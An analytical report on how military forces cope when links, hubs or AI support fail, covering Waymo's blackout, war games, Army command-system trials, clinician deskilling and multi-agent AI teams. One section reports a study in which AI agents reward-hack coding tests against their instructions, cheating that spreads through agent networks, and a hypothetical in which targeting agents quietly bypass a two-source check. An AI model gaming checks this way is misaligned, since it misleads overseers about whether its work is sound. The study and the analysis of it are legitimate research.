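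The evidence favours Anthropic on whether it can change or shut off Claude once the model runs on government systems. At a hearing in California, the government's lawyer did not dispute that the company cannot do either, according to S&P Global. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without permission, though an audit was under way. The courts split on the wider dispute. A court in California ruled one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk unlawful, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

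Where the model runs matters more here than whose account of the motives is right. A copy installed on a classified network keeps working even if its maker objects, goes bankrupt or loses its own servers, whereas a model reached over the internet can become unavailable within hours. The only documented cutoff came from the users' own government.

### Waymo's cars in the dark

The civilian case involves far more autonomy than any of the military ones. Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco that can send questions to a remote employee, whom Waymo calls a fleet response agent, when a situation is unclear. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, including traffic lights.

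A Waymo car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes asks a person to confirm. On the day of a San Francisco power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests for confirmation came at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited where they were. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars freezing mid-ride. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, report stalled cars blocking main roads, and one city official said they had impeded emergency vehicles. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

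By Waymo's account, the cautious default overloaded the people who were supposed to help. Suppose the staff can answer 10 questions a minute and the cars normally send 6. At 9 a minute, there would be short waits. At 12 a minute, the queue would grow by two cars every minute, so after an hour 120 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait 12 minutes. Each stationary car also blocks others, some of which may then need help, much as rerouted traffic overloads the next node in Motter and Lai's network. A fleet twice as large with the same staff would reach that point in a smaller blackout. Waymo says that it wrote the confirmation rule early in its deployment, that the rule had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining the rule for the size of its fleet.

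Every car could act safely on its own and apparently had a working connection, but the cars relied on a shared pool of human attention, which ran out. The same could happen to drones that need an operator's approval before attacking. An operator who approves one request every few minutes on a normal day might face fifty at once when jamming disrupts the whole swarm, and each drone would be circling within range of enemy guns while it waited for an answer.

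Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they cross junctions with dead traffic lights "more decisively", with fewer requests for human confirmation. That seems reasonable for a taxi. In weapons, the same change would remove the human check in the confusing conditions for which armed forces want one. Armed forces could instead add reserve operators, or have drones return home when the queue for operators gets too long. Both options would mean forgoing attacks that a bolder rule would have allowed.

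### Hub, fallback and practice

| Case | What failed for everyone at once | Fallback | In use before the failure? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Modem management system | Landlines, then Starlink | Landlines, daily | Two days for Ukraine's connections |
| Starlink, 2022 | Coverage, on the supplier's order | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Starlink, 2025 | Core software | Strike drones as scouts | Partly | 2.5 hours |
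| Starlink, 2026 (Russia) | Unapproved terminals | Radio, cable, mesh, Russian satellites | Yes, in earlier years | Partial in days, incomplete after a month |
| US intelligence, 2025 | Feed from one ally | Own drones, European allies | Partly | About a week |
| Gaza border, 2023 | Cameras, masts, war room | Riflemen at the base | Not for an attack this size | Over 10 hours at Nahal Oz base |
| Gulf cloud, 2026 | Two of three Emirati zones | Copies in other regions | Only for some customers | Prolonged |
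| Anthropic models, 2026 | Access to two models | Older models | Yes | 19 days |
| Waymo, 2025 | Remote staff's capacity | Parking the cars | Not on this scale | Not announced in its account |

Every case involved a hub, which is partly why it made the news. Losses were modest where people already used the fallback for ordinary work, as with Ukraine's landlines and the older AI models, and severe where the fallback existed mainly in plans, as with the defenders of Nahal Oz. Russia falls between the two, since it had neglected its old skills and equipment but still had them. Ukraine's second Starlink outage suggests that three years of daily dependence had not made units helpless, though the outage was short.

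Recovery time seems to depend less on the size of the failure than on who has to act. Engineers fixed a worldwide software fault in an evening, but replacing modems took weeks, and replacing data centres takes longer. Where a government or company had cut the link on purpose, it came back when someone reversed the decision. Spare equipment at the front could not have sped that up, and only a second supplier or a local copy helps in such cases.

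These nine cases are a poor sample, however, because journalists are more likely to report outages that do serious damage. Suppose 100 links fail in a year, and users cope with 90 of the failures without much trouble. If the press reports nine of the 10 harmful failures and nine of the other 90, readers will conclude that half of all outages do serious damage, when only a tenth do. Zhora's first remark about Viasat was reported worldwide, but his correction reached far fewer people.

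Secrecy creates the opposite bias. Armies hide their worst failures from their enemies, and the Pentagon has disclosed nothing about the Gulf strikes. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Aviation accident investigators deal with this problem by collecting reports of near misses as well as crashes. A military that logged every lost link, including those its staff fixed quickly, could work out how often its fallbacks work. Even a classified log would be more useful to it than nine press stories.

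## Military exercises and trials with communications cut

In an exercise, a force can choose which link to lose and record what follows, which is rarely possible in a war. The most famous example is an American war game from 2002, which predates modern AI. Its record supports a narrower claim than the one people often cite it to prove, that networked forces are brittle.

### The fleet that lost to couriers

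Joint Forces Command ran the war game Millennium Challenge to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let American forces win quickly. The game cost $250 million, and 13,500 people took part over 23 days, some in the field and the rest through linked computer simulations. An American headquarters of 350 people, called Blue, fought a team of 90, called Red, who played a Gulf state resembling Iraq or Iran in an imagined 2007. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reconstructs the game from interviews with most of the senior officers.

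Red's commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who assumed that Blue could intercept anything he transmitted. He explains his methods in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio, and subordinates who had known one another for years worked from broad orders. The controllers who scripted Blue's intelligence assumed that once Blue destroyed certain communications sites, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red worked. The planners of the 1991 bombing had made much the same mistake about Iraqi commanders' use of radio.

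On 26 July about two thirds of the aircraft Van Riper intended to use rehearsed the attack over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue. The next day Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis defences. Nineteen ships sank, including the carrier, in what Van Riper remembered as five or ten minutes.

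Red did this without cutting the fleet's links. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing, General Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, spoke proudly of Blue's connections. He said that Blue's commander had stayed in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying to his command ship, and had lost contact for only about 15 minutes. The game is therefore evidence that a force can be overwhelmed with its network intact. It is also evidence that a force can carry out one large attack without radio if it has planned and rehearsed it, much as Iran's missile crews could fire at targets chosen before the war.

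The team of Van Riper, Red's commander, entered his position in the simulation from 1 August, but Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August the controllers wrote his location into the script each day, which allowed a Blue raid to kill him on schedule on 9 August in the game's only successful decapitation strike.

### Why the lessons are disputed

Kernan had the sunken ships refloated. According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had already checked the simulation's results. When the controllers discovered that a flaw had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, the officer removed every hit by those missiles, which reduced the losses by one cruiser. The controllers still ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. Van Riper says they worked backwards from the minimum number of ships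 Blue needed to continue.

They also barred Red from starting an attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., although Blue could attack during those hours from 29 July. They made Red place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command of Red after six days.

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by calling the event a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to that point. Zenko found that, later in the 752-page report, the command admits it constrained the Red force "to the point where the end state was scripted". Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, notes that the official verdict on the loss of the carrier group was "moderately unsuccessful".

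Kernan had a reasonable case for refloating the ships, because the troops who were to make a real landing were available for only 36 hours and would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk. But that does not justify claiming afterwards that the concepts had passed. U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) reports that Japanese officers sank several of their own carriers when they rehearsed the Battle of Midway, and that the umpires cancelled the sinkings. Japan then lost four carriers in the battle.

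Sceptics attribute Red's victory partly to faults in the simulation. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, draws on an interview with generals who took part. By that account, operators had switched off the model of the ships' defences because it kept trying to shoot down airliners, and the software had moved the simulated ships close to shore to match the real ones. The blogger says he cannot tell which version is true, and the official report doesn't mention either fault. Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet*, reconstructed the naval side for the Navy and record the two groups of ships only as "hit". They complain that analysts could not see the rules inside the simulation, which is probably why nobody has settled the argument.

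The blogger has also heard that Red's motorcycle couriers delivered messages as fast as radio. That would matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use couriers as a fallback, because a courier riding at 60 kilometres an hour needs two hours to take a question to a headquarters 60 kilometres away and bring back the answer. A force can accept that delay before a planned attack, but not while it is chasing targets that move every ten minutes.

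### Brigades in the desert

The US Army routinely cuts links at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, with simulated fire and real jamming. There are stories of units that froze when their shared map failed, but these are hard to trace to a record that names the unit and the link it lost.

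The published accounts are milder. Captain Jake Thomas told Breaking Defense that the centre was repeatedly seeing "an over-reliance on technology", and according to the article, visiting units often cannot adapt well enough to fight effectively on backup systems. The brigades faced AI-generated disinformation as well as jamming, so they had to cope with corrupted information as well as cut links. *Preventing the Collapse* (Schoellhorn, 2020) opens with a brigade commander frustrated that, after a promising start, his staff can give him only a grim and partial picture of his own force. Schoellhorn, an Army lieutenant colonel, does not name the brigade, and the scene may combine several cases. He blames friction in general.

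Working without screens seems to need more practice at other training centres too. In the U.S. Army's *Winning with Sustainment*, trainers at a centre in Europe reviewed their reports on supply headquarters from 2022 to 2024 and found that the use of analog products, such as paper charts, was among the four areas that most often needed more training.

The U.S. Army's *Logistics Evolution at the National Training Center* describes how a brigade deliberately gave up some of its links by moving its satellite equipment from its command posts to a support site far behind the front. The posts became smaller, easier to move and harder to find, and they relied mainly on radio and a vehicle-mounted tracking and messaging system. But the brigade concluded that it could not succeed in a large war without a connection to its higher headquarters, and that connection now ran through the support site.

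A unit that has lost its connection also needs permission to act. The US Navy's Large Scale Exercise in 2025 had 880 planners, who could feed real and simulated events to crews at sea and in port. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the exercise aimed partly to check which authorities to delegate to lower commanders beforehand, "instead of waiting for crisis". Few published exercises have explicitly aimed to test such pre-delegation.

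### What the Pentagon's testers know

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has learned little about whether joint networks would survive an attack, because much of the testing has not happened. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2025 report that testers had collected too little data to evaluate how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the linked systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations, would hold up under cyberattack. The report repeated advice from the two previous annual reports.

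Bertuca (2025) reports in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the testers also lack the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI, cyberattack and electronic warfare. They are still building the networks needed to connect sensors to weapons in a realistic trial. These limits do not show that the systems are fragile, but DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* observes that realistic tests routinely reveal new weaknesses, so a system that has not had one probably has undiscovered faults.

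The joint command network is also hard to test because each service builds its own part, and a part can pass its own test and still fail when a neighbouring one goes down. *Defense Command and Control*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan for connecting all its forces, as a concept for guiding investment rather than a single weapon system. The Pentagon requested more than $1.4 billion for it in fiscal 2025.

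### The Army's new command system

The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the closest thing to a public trial of an AI-integrated command system under attack. It replaces separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data and AI applications, for use at every level from the individual soldier to a corps. The Army held the first field test at Fort Irwin in March 2025, according to its *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). That July it awarded the contract for a larger prototype to a team led by the defence company Anduril.

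On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo identifying "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in the NGC2 prototype. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the memo advised treating the system as a "very high risk". According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the Army replied that it had mitigated the problems, which concerned an early version. Both statements can be true, but outsiders have only the Army's word for its reply. Weak security matters most for corrupted links, since an intruder who can alter the shared data doesn't need to jam the link.

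The trials then grew to involve a whole division. During the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, a red team attacked the 4th Infantry Division for several weeks. Breaking Defense, which watched the red team, calls it the first time the Army had combined jamming with space, GPS and cyber threats against the network while units were moving. In July the division used NGC2 in a simulated battle across the 1,000 square miles of Fort Irwin. On 29 July the Army announced that the system was ready to spread across the force, starting with I Corps headquarters.

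| Event | Scale | What happened to the links | Who judged | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | 13,500 people | Red avoided radio; Blue's network kept working | Joint Forces Command | Whether rapid decisive operations worked |
| National Training Center | One brigade at a time | Real jamming | The centre's trainers | Whether the brigade was ready for war |
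| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | A division | Jamming, with space, GPS and cyber threats | The Army | Which jamming techniques worked best |
| Fort Irwin, July 2026 | A division | Accidental faults; deliberate cuts not disclosed | The Army | Whether NGC2 worked for a whole division |

In the U.S. Army announcement *Army leaders* (2026), officials say that NGC2 speeds up decisions and lets soldiers attack more targets, but they give no figures and do not say which links the opposing force cut. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized".

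Reporters who visited saw some links fail by accident. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connectivity problems, and that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards would help the division if it lost its network, but they may disappear as the tablets become familiar. A trial in 2026 would then overstate how well the same division could cope in 2030.

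During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it. This protects the force from a corrupted application, but a false alarm would cut off a healthy one. NGC2 has more than 40 applications, so if each set off one false alarm a year, the division would lose a healthy application about every nine days. An enemy who learned what triggered the alarm could set it off whenever he chose.

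### Has anyone unplugged the AI?

Neither the Army nor Axios describes a run at Fort Irwin in which controllers cut the division off from its AI and measured the difference. Ivy Mass came closer, since the red team attacked the network that the software depends on. But measuring the AI's value under such an attack requires comparing what the same staff achieve with it and without it. No such comparison seems to be public, so the curve R(f) still has no published points for an AI-integrated headquarters. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril and Palantir will supply a system that shares data between devices in the field and distant servers. A good first measurement would be how much of the AI keeps working on a tablet that has lost its connection to those servers.

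Trials of AI planning aids have mostly focused on speed rather than on what happens when links are cut. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, known as DASH, in which software proposed courses of action to officers managing an air battle, mainly to see how quickly it produced workable options. Similarly, leaders of the Army's effort say in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that their goal is human decisions "at machine speed". Speed measured with the software running cannot show how fast the same officers would plan if they lost it halfway through a battle.

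Exercises are also likely to understate the damage when links do fail, because time with troops is scarce and controllers want to use it. If a headquarters could work normally for six hours on its stored map and then fell to a fifth of its usual output, it would average 40 per cent over a full day without the network. Controllers who restored the network after two hours so that training could continue would record no loss. Gallup and colleagues noticed a related gap in the Navy's experiments, which had never given staffs many targets in a short time. Nobody knew how the process would perform under that load, which a staff that has just lost its software is especially likely to face.

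Other features of exercises exaggerate the problem. The regiment at Fort Irwin always fights on the same ground and knows where a visiting brigade is likely to put its antennas, while the brigade is there for only a few weeks. Every transmitter in an exercise is also within a known boundary, which makes jamming easier than in a war. These advantages probably matter most in the first hours, when the visitors are still learning, but the effects that a restored link hides, such as old data and tired staff, build up over days. For a force that depends on AI, a short exercise is therefore more likely to overstate how well the system copes with lost links than to understate it.

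## Experiments on people and AI agents after a loss of support

Exercises rarely take the software away for long enough to measure what a staff can do without it. Experiments can measure this because researchers choose who gets an aid, for how long, and when to switch it off. Psychologists have run such studies for decades on people who take over from machines. Studies of AI agents working in teams are much newer, and most keep every member in place while examining how a team's structure affects its errors.

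### When the machine stops

The best-known summary of the research on people is a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) by the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues. It found that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues restate this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

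The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance improved with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsened with every step, and 0 if there was no pattern. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a breakdown, when people had to do the automated task by hand. People also knew less about what was going on as automation increased (−0.29), which may be why they struggled to take over.

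Most of the harm seemed to come when machines went from only collecting and analysing information to also recommending or choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. But the distinction fits military software well. Maven's yellow boxes around possible targets are analysis, while its ranked list of weapons is a recommendation. If the finding holds, officers who have picked from the list for a year will have more trouble without it than analysts will have without the boxes.

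Rank correlations measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. An average of −0.34 could go with a performance loss of 5 per cent or 50 per cent, so the meta-analysis can't be used to set a value of R for a headquarters that loses its AI. It is also weak evidence about experienced staff, because 14 of the 18 experiments used students. In one experiment, US Air Force personnel who were new to rerouting drones did routine work worse with more automation, contrary to the overall pattern.

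None of the 18 experiments let people practise with a failed machine beforehand. Armed forces can do that cheaply, so the results apply better to a staff that has never switched off its software than to one that does so every month.

### Nuclear crews and drivers

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from a more realistic setting. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) gave licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator different degrees of automated help with their procedures. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

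Wickens and colleagues reply that the study simulated the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant stuck open while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also object that the study had only eight crews in each condition, did not measure routine performance, and tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own answers to researchers' questions, however, did follow the predicted pattern.

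The objection about the valve seems right, and it makes the study more useful for command, because a headquarters faces both kinds of surprise. An enemy attack from an unexpected direction while the software is running resembles the stuck valve, and the nuclear crews are a reassuring precedent for it. The student experiments are closer to what happens when the enemy cuts the link to the software, although students are less like officers than the nuclear crews are.

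In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple systems can't predict how people will perform in complex ones. That would be a good reason to distrust a forecast of how badly a headquarters will do, but not a reason to expect it to do well.

Research on driving suggests that how people use the time a machine saves them matters as much as the machine itself. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, reports that drivers with automated help become less aware of the road than manual drivers when they turn to other tasks. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, still have to watch the road, while drivers of highly automated cars can look away. Armed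 forces buy targeting software to let a small staff handle many more targets, so the time it saves is already taken up by other work when the link fails.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The most discussed evidence on modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The software was switched on or off according to the date of the examination, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

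The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell by about a fifth, whereas the output of the invented gun crews whose manual skill had lapsed fell by two thirds.

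But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who suggests that tiredness or hurry could explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those early rates were partly luck.

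Another of the study's figures supports the sceptics. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had any AI. Either the software made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or something else about those months, such as the patients, lowered everyone's results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill and treats the result as an early signal.

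The same figures show how a military trial could mislead. An evaluator who arrived after the software did would compare 25.3 per cent with AI to 22.4 per cent without it and conclude that AI adds three points, but the doctors' results with AI were three points lower than their results before it was introduced. Similarly, switching off an AI system that officers have used for a year shows how much they now depend on it, which may be more than it ever improved their performance. A fair test needs a second group of staffs who have never used the system.

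### Taking the AI away for good

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before the AI was introduced, with it, and after it was removed entirely. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

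| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the gain almost disappeared.

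The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish drop could therefore reflect a habit of looking less carefully that wears off once people know no help is coming. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

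When a link is cut in war, the situation at first resembles the Polish one, since the staff used the software yesterday and expect it back tomorrow. The Norwegian trial provides little evidence about those first hours. If a doctor did a fifth worse in the first ten examinations after losing the AI and then recovered, the average over 100 examinations would fall only from 28.3 to 27.7 per cent. Nobody would notice that drop, but in a headquarters under attack the first ten decisions could be the ones that matter.

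### Teams of AI agents

A staff that includes AI agents also raises the question of how to connect the agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each arrangement the same total amount of computation.

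| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Estimated error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody; the answers are joined at the end | 37.0% | 11 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent with every other | 47.7% | 26 | 7.8 |
| Central | A coordinator with each worker | 46.3% | 28 | 4.4 |
| Layered | A coordinator with each worker, and some workers with each other | 45.2% | 44 | 5.1 |

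The amplification factors in the last column estimate how much extra computation the agents' errors caused, not how much more often the agents failed. The estimates come from records of the agents' work. Independent agents had a factor of 17.2, but they failed 63 per cent of tasks against 53 per cent for the single agent, or about 1.2 times as often. The other three teams failed about as often as the single agent. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once they had accounted for other features of the teams.

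Still, the ordering makes sense. A coordinator reads each worker's answer before using it and catches some of the mistakes, peers catch some of one another's, and independent agents have nobody to check them. The layered teams had both kinds of check, but this made coordination harder. They misread messages, disagreed about who was doing what, or worked from different versions of the facts in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for central teams.

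Kim and colleagues did not remove any agents or messages. Their independent teams, however, give a rough idea of what remains of a central team that loses its coordinator while the workers' answers still get through. Averaged over all the tasks, R would be 37.0 ÷ 46.3, or 0.80. Financial analysis divides easily into separate parts, and there R would be about 0.87. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, it would be 0.60. (This is generous to the central team, since workers who were used to a coordinator would probably do worse than workers who had never had one.)

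On the planning task, a single agent working alone solved 57 per cent, twice as much as the central team and more than three times as much as the independent one. A cut-off unit may therefore do a sequential job well if it has everything the job needs, as a tank crew does, but the danger is in giving it only part of such a job.

Peer-to-peer teams did as well as centralized ones when every link worked, so a force that chose them would lose little in normal conditions. Ullah and colleagues' results with auction teams suggest that it would do better when radio range was short. But when everyone talks to everyone, the number of steps grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 steps per task for a team of ten, against 7 for one agent. An army could not run that way, and would need small groups of peers with sparse links between them.

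### Links that carry faults

In the studies so far, losing a link meant losing help. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows the opposite case. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to write code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time.

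Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

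In a hypothetical military version, reconnaissance agents must confirm each target with two separate sources, but a bug in the form rejects some genuine pairs. One agent finds that it can get a target through by entering the same drone image twice under two names. Other agents see that this works and do the same. Nobody meant to remove the second check, but targets can now pass without it, and every form still looks complete.

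In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat still copied it. Agents can learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. This limits the case for a central coordinator, who can intercept an error only if the other agents haven't already seen it. A command system that leaves a discredited report on the shared map with a warning label may have the same problem.

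The choice of model makes a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The agents in the networks all ran a single OpenAI model, so the 44 per cent rate does not hold for every model. More capable models are not always more resistant. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that larger models agree with one another almost completely and correct few errors, while smaller ones keep more independence. Vaid also cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats more often than a rival did. In Ullah and colleagues' simulation, however, the stronger model resisted false reports better, so a model may resist one kind of fault and pass on another.

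### When cutting a link helps

The network models suggest how many links an army would have to lose before faults stopped spreading. In a random network, a message keeps travelling only while pk, the average number of surviving links per node, is greater than 1. A fault needs more surviving links to spread, because the agents who receive it must also adopt it. If each agent adopts it with probability c, the fault keeps spreading only while pkc is greater than 1.

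With Vaid's six neighbours and a rough value of 44 per cent for c, the fault dies out once fewer than 38 per cent of the links survive, since 1 ÷ (6 × 0.44) is 0.38. A true order that everyone obeys keeps spreading until fewer than 17 per cent survive. A network that has lost between 62 and 83 per cent of its links would therefore still carry orders, but the cheating would die out. A designer could aim for that range by giving agents fewer links from the start.

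The real range is probably narrower. *From Spark to Fire* describes a similar threshold for errors in teams of language models, and in its model an agent's chance of adopting an error rises with each neighbour that has already adopted it. More importantly, the argument applies only to faults that some agents reject. If every unit automatically accepts whatever headquarters sends, c is 1, and a forged order spreads as far as a genuine one.

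Agents also need links to send corrections. When the honest agents in Vaid's networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated after one warning.

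The timing of a cut matters. A unit that loses its link before a fault arrives avoids the fault, but one cut off just afterwards keeps it and misses the warning. An enemy who can both plant a false report and jam a radio would plant the report first, and defenders who isolate a suspect system have to do it quickly.

Isolation also works better with a restart. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen none. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. A cut-off headquarters could clear its AI agents' memories and restart them from the orders and the confirmed reports. The agents would lose some useful context, and somebody would have to decide which reports count as confirmed.

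### What carries over to a headquarters

The evidence on people suggests that staff who let software choose for them, and never practise without it, are likely to do worse when it stops. How much worse is unknown, because no study above measured a military staff after a sudden loss of AI. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School project, examined AI aids for air and missile defence by working through three scenarios on paper. One hazard it identifies is the opposite of dependence, in which crews distrust the aid and ignore it, and so gain as little from a working link as from a severed one.

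High stakes may not protect people from relying too much on a machine. The Polish doctors had real patients, and a missed adenoma can become cancer. But they seldom learned of their misses, whereas gunners who fire at the wrong place often find out within minutes and can adjust. That should help them recover faster than doctors, at least when they can still see where the shells land.

Fatigue suggests that losing AI support could harm a headquarters more than these studies indicate. The doctors worked in outpatient clinics and the students in short sessions, whereas a headquarters that has lost its software has more work per person and may face days of it without proper sleep. Medical researchers rightly worry that the heavier caseload in Poland makes it impossible to isolate the AI's effect. A commander would face the effects of AI use and a heavier workload together, so the combined drop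 of a fifth might be more relevant than either effect alone.

Scale is harder to judge. The colonoscopy studies had 19 and 13 doctors, and Kim and colleagues' teams had at most nine agents. Vaid's 256 agents are closer to the number of posts in a large command system, but they all did the same job with the same model. Real posts do different jobs, so a shortcut that works for a reconnaissance agent may be useless to one that plans fuel deliveries, which should slow the spread of faults. But officers may copy a colleague's shortcut as readily as the agents did, and no study here mixed people and AI agents in one network.

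None of the experiments included an enemy who could exploit the loss of support. Polyps do not react when doctors lose their AI, but an army that knows its opponent has lost its software will send decoys at that moment. In Vaid's experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An attacker might therefore get much further by taking over one agent and letting it invent the fault than by writing the false message by hand.

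## Whether forces that are cut off escalate

The experiments on doctors and AI agents measured how well they did a job after losing support, but not whether anybody could have told them to stop. A government urgently needs that ability when it wants to end a war or keep it from spreading.

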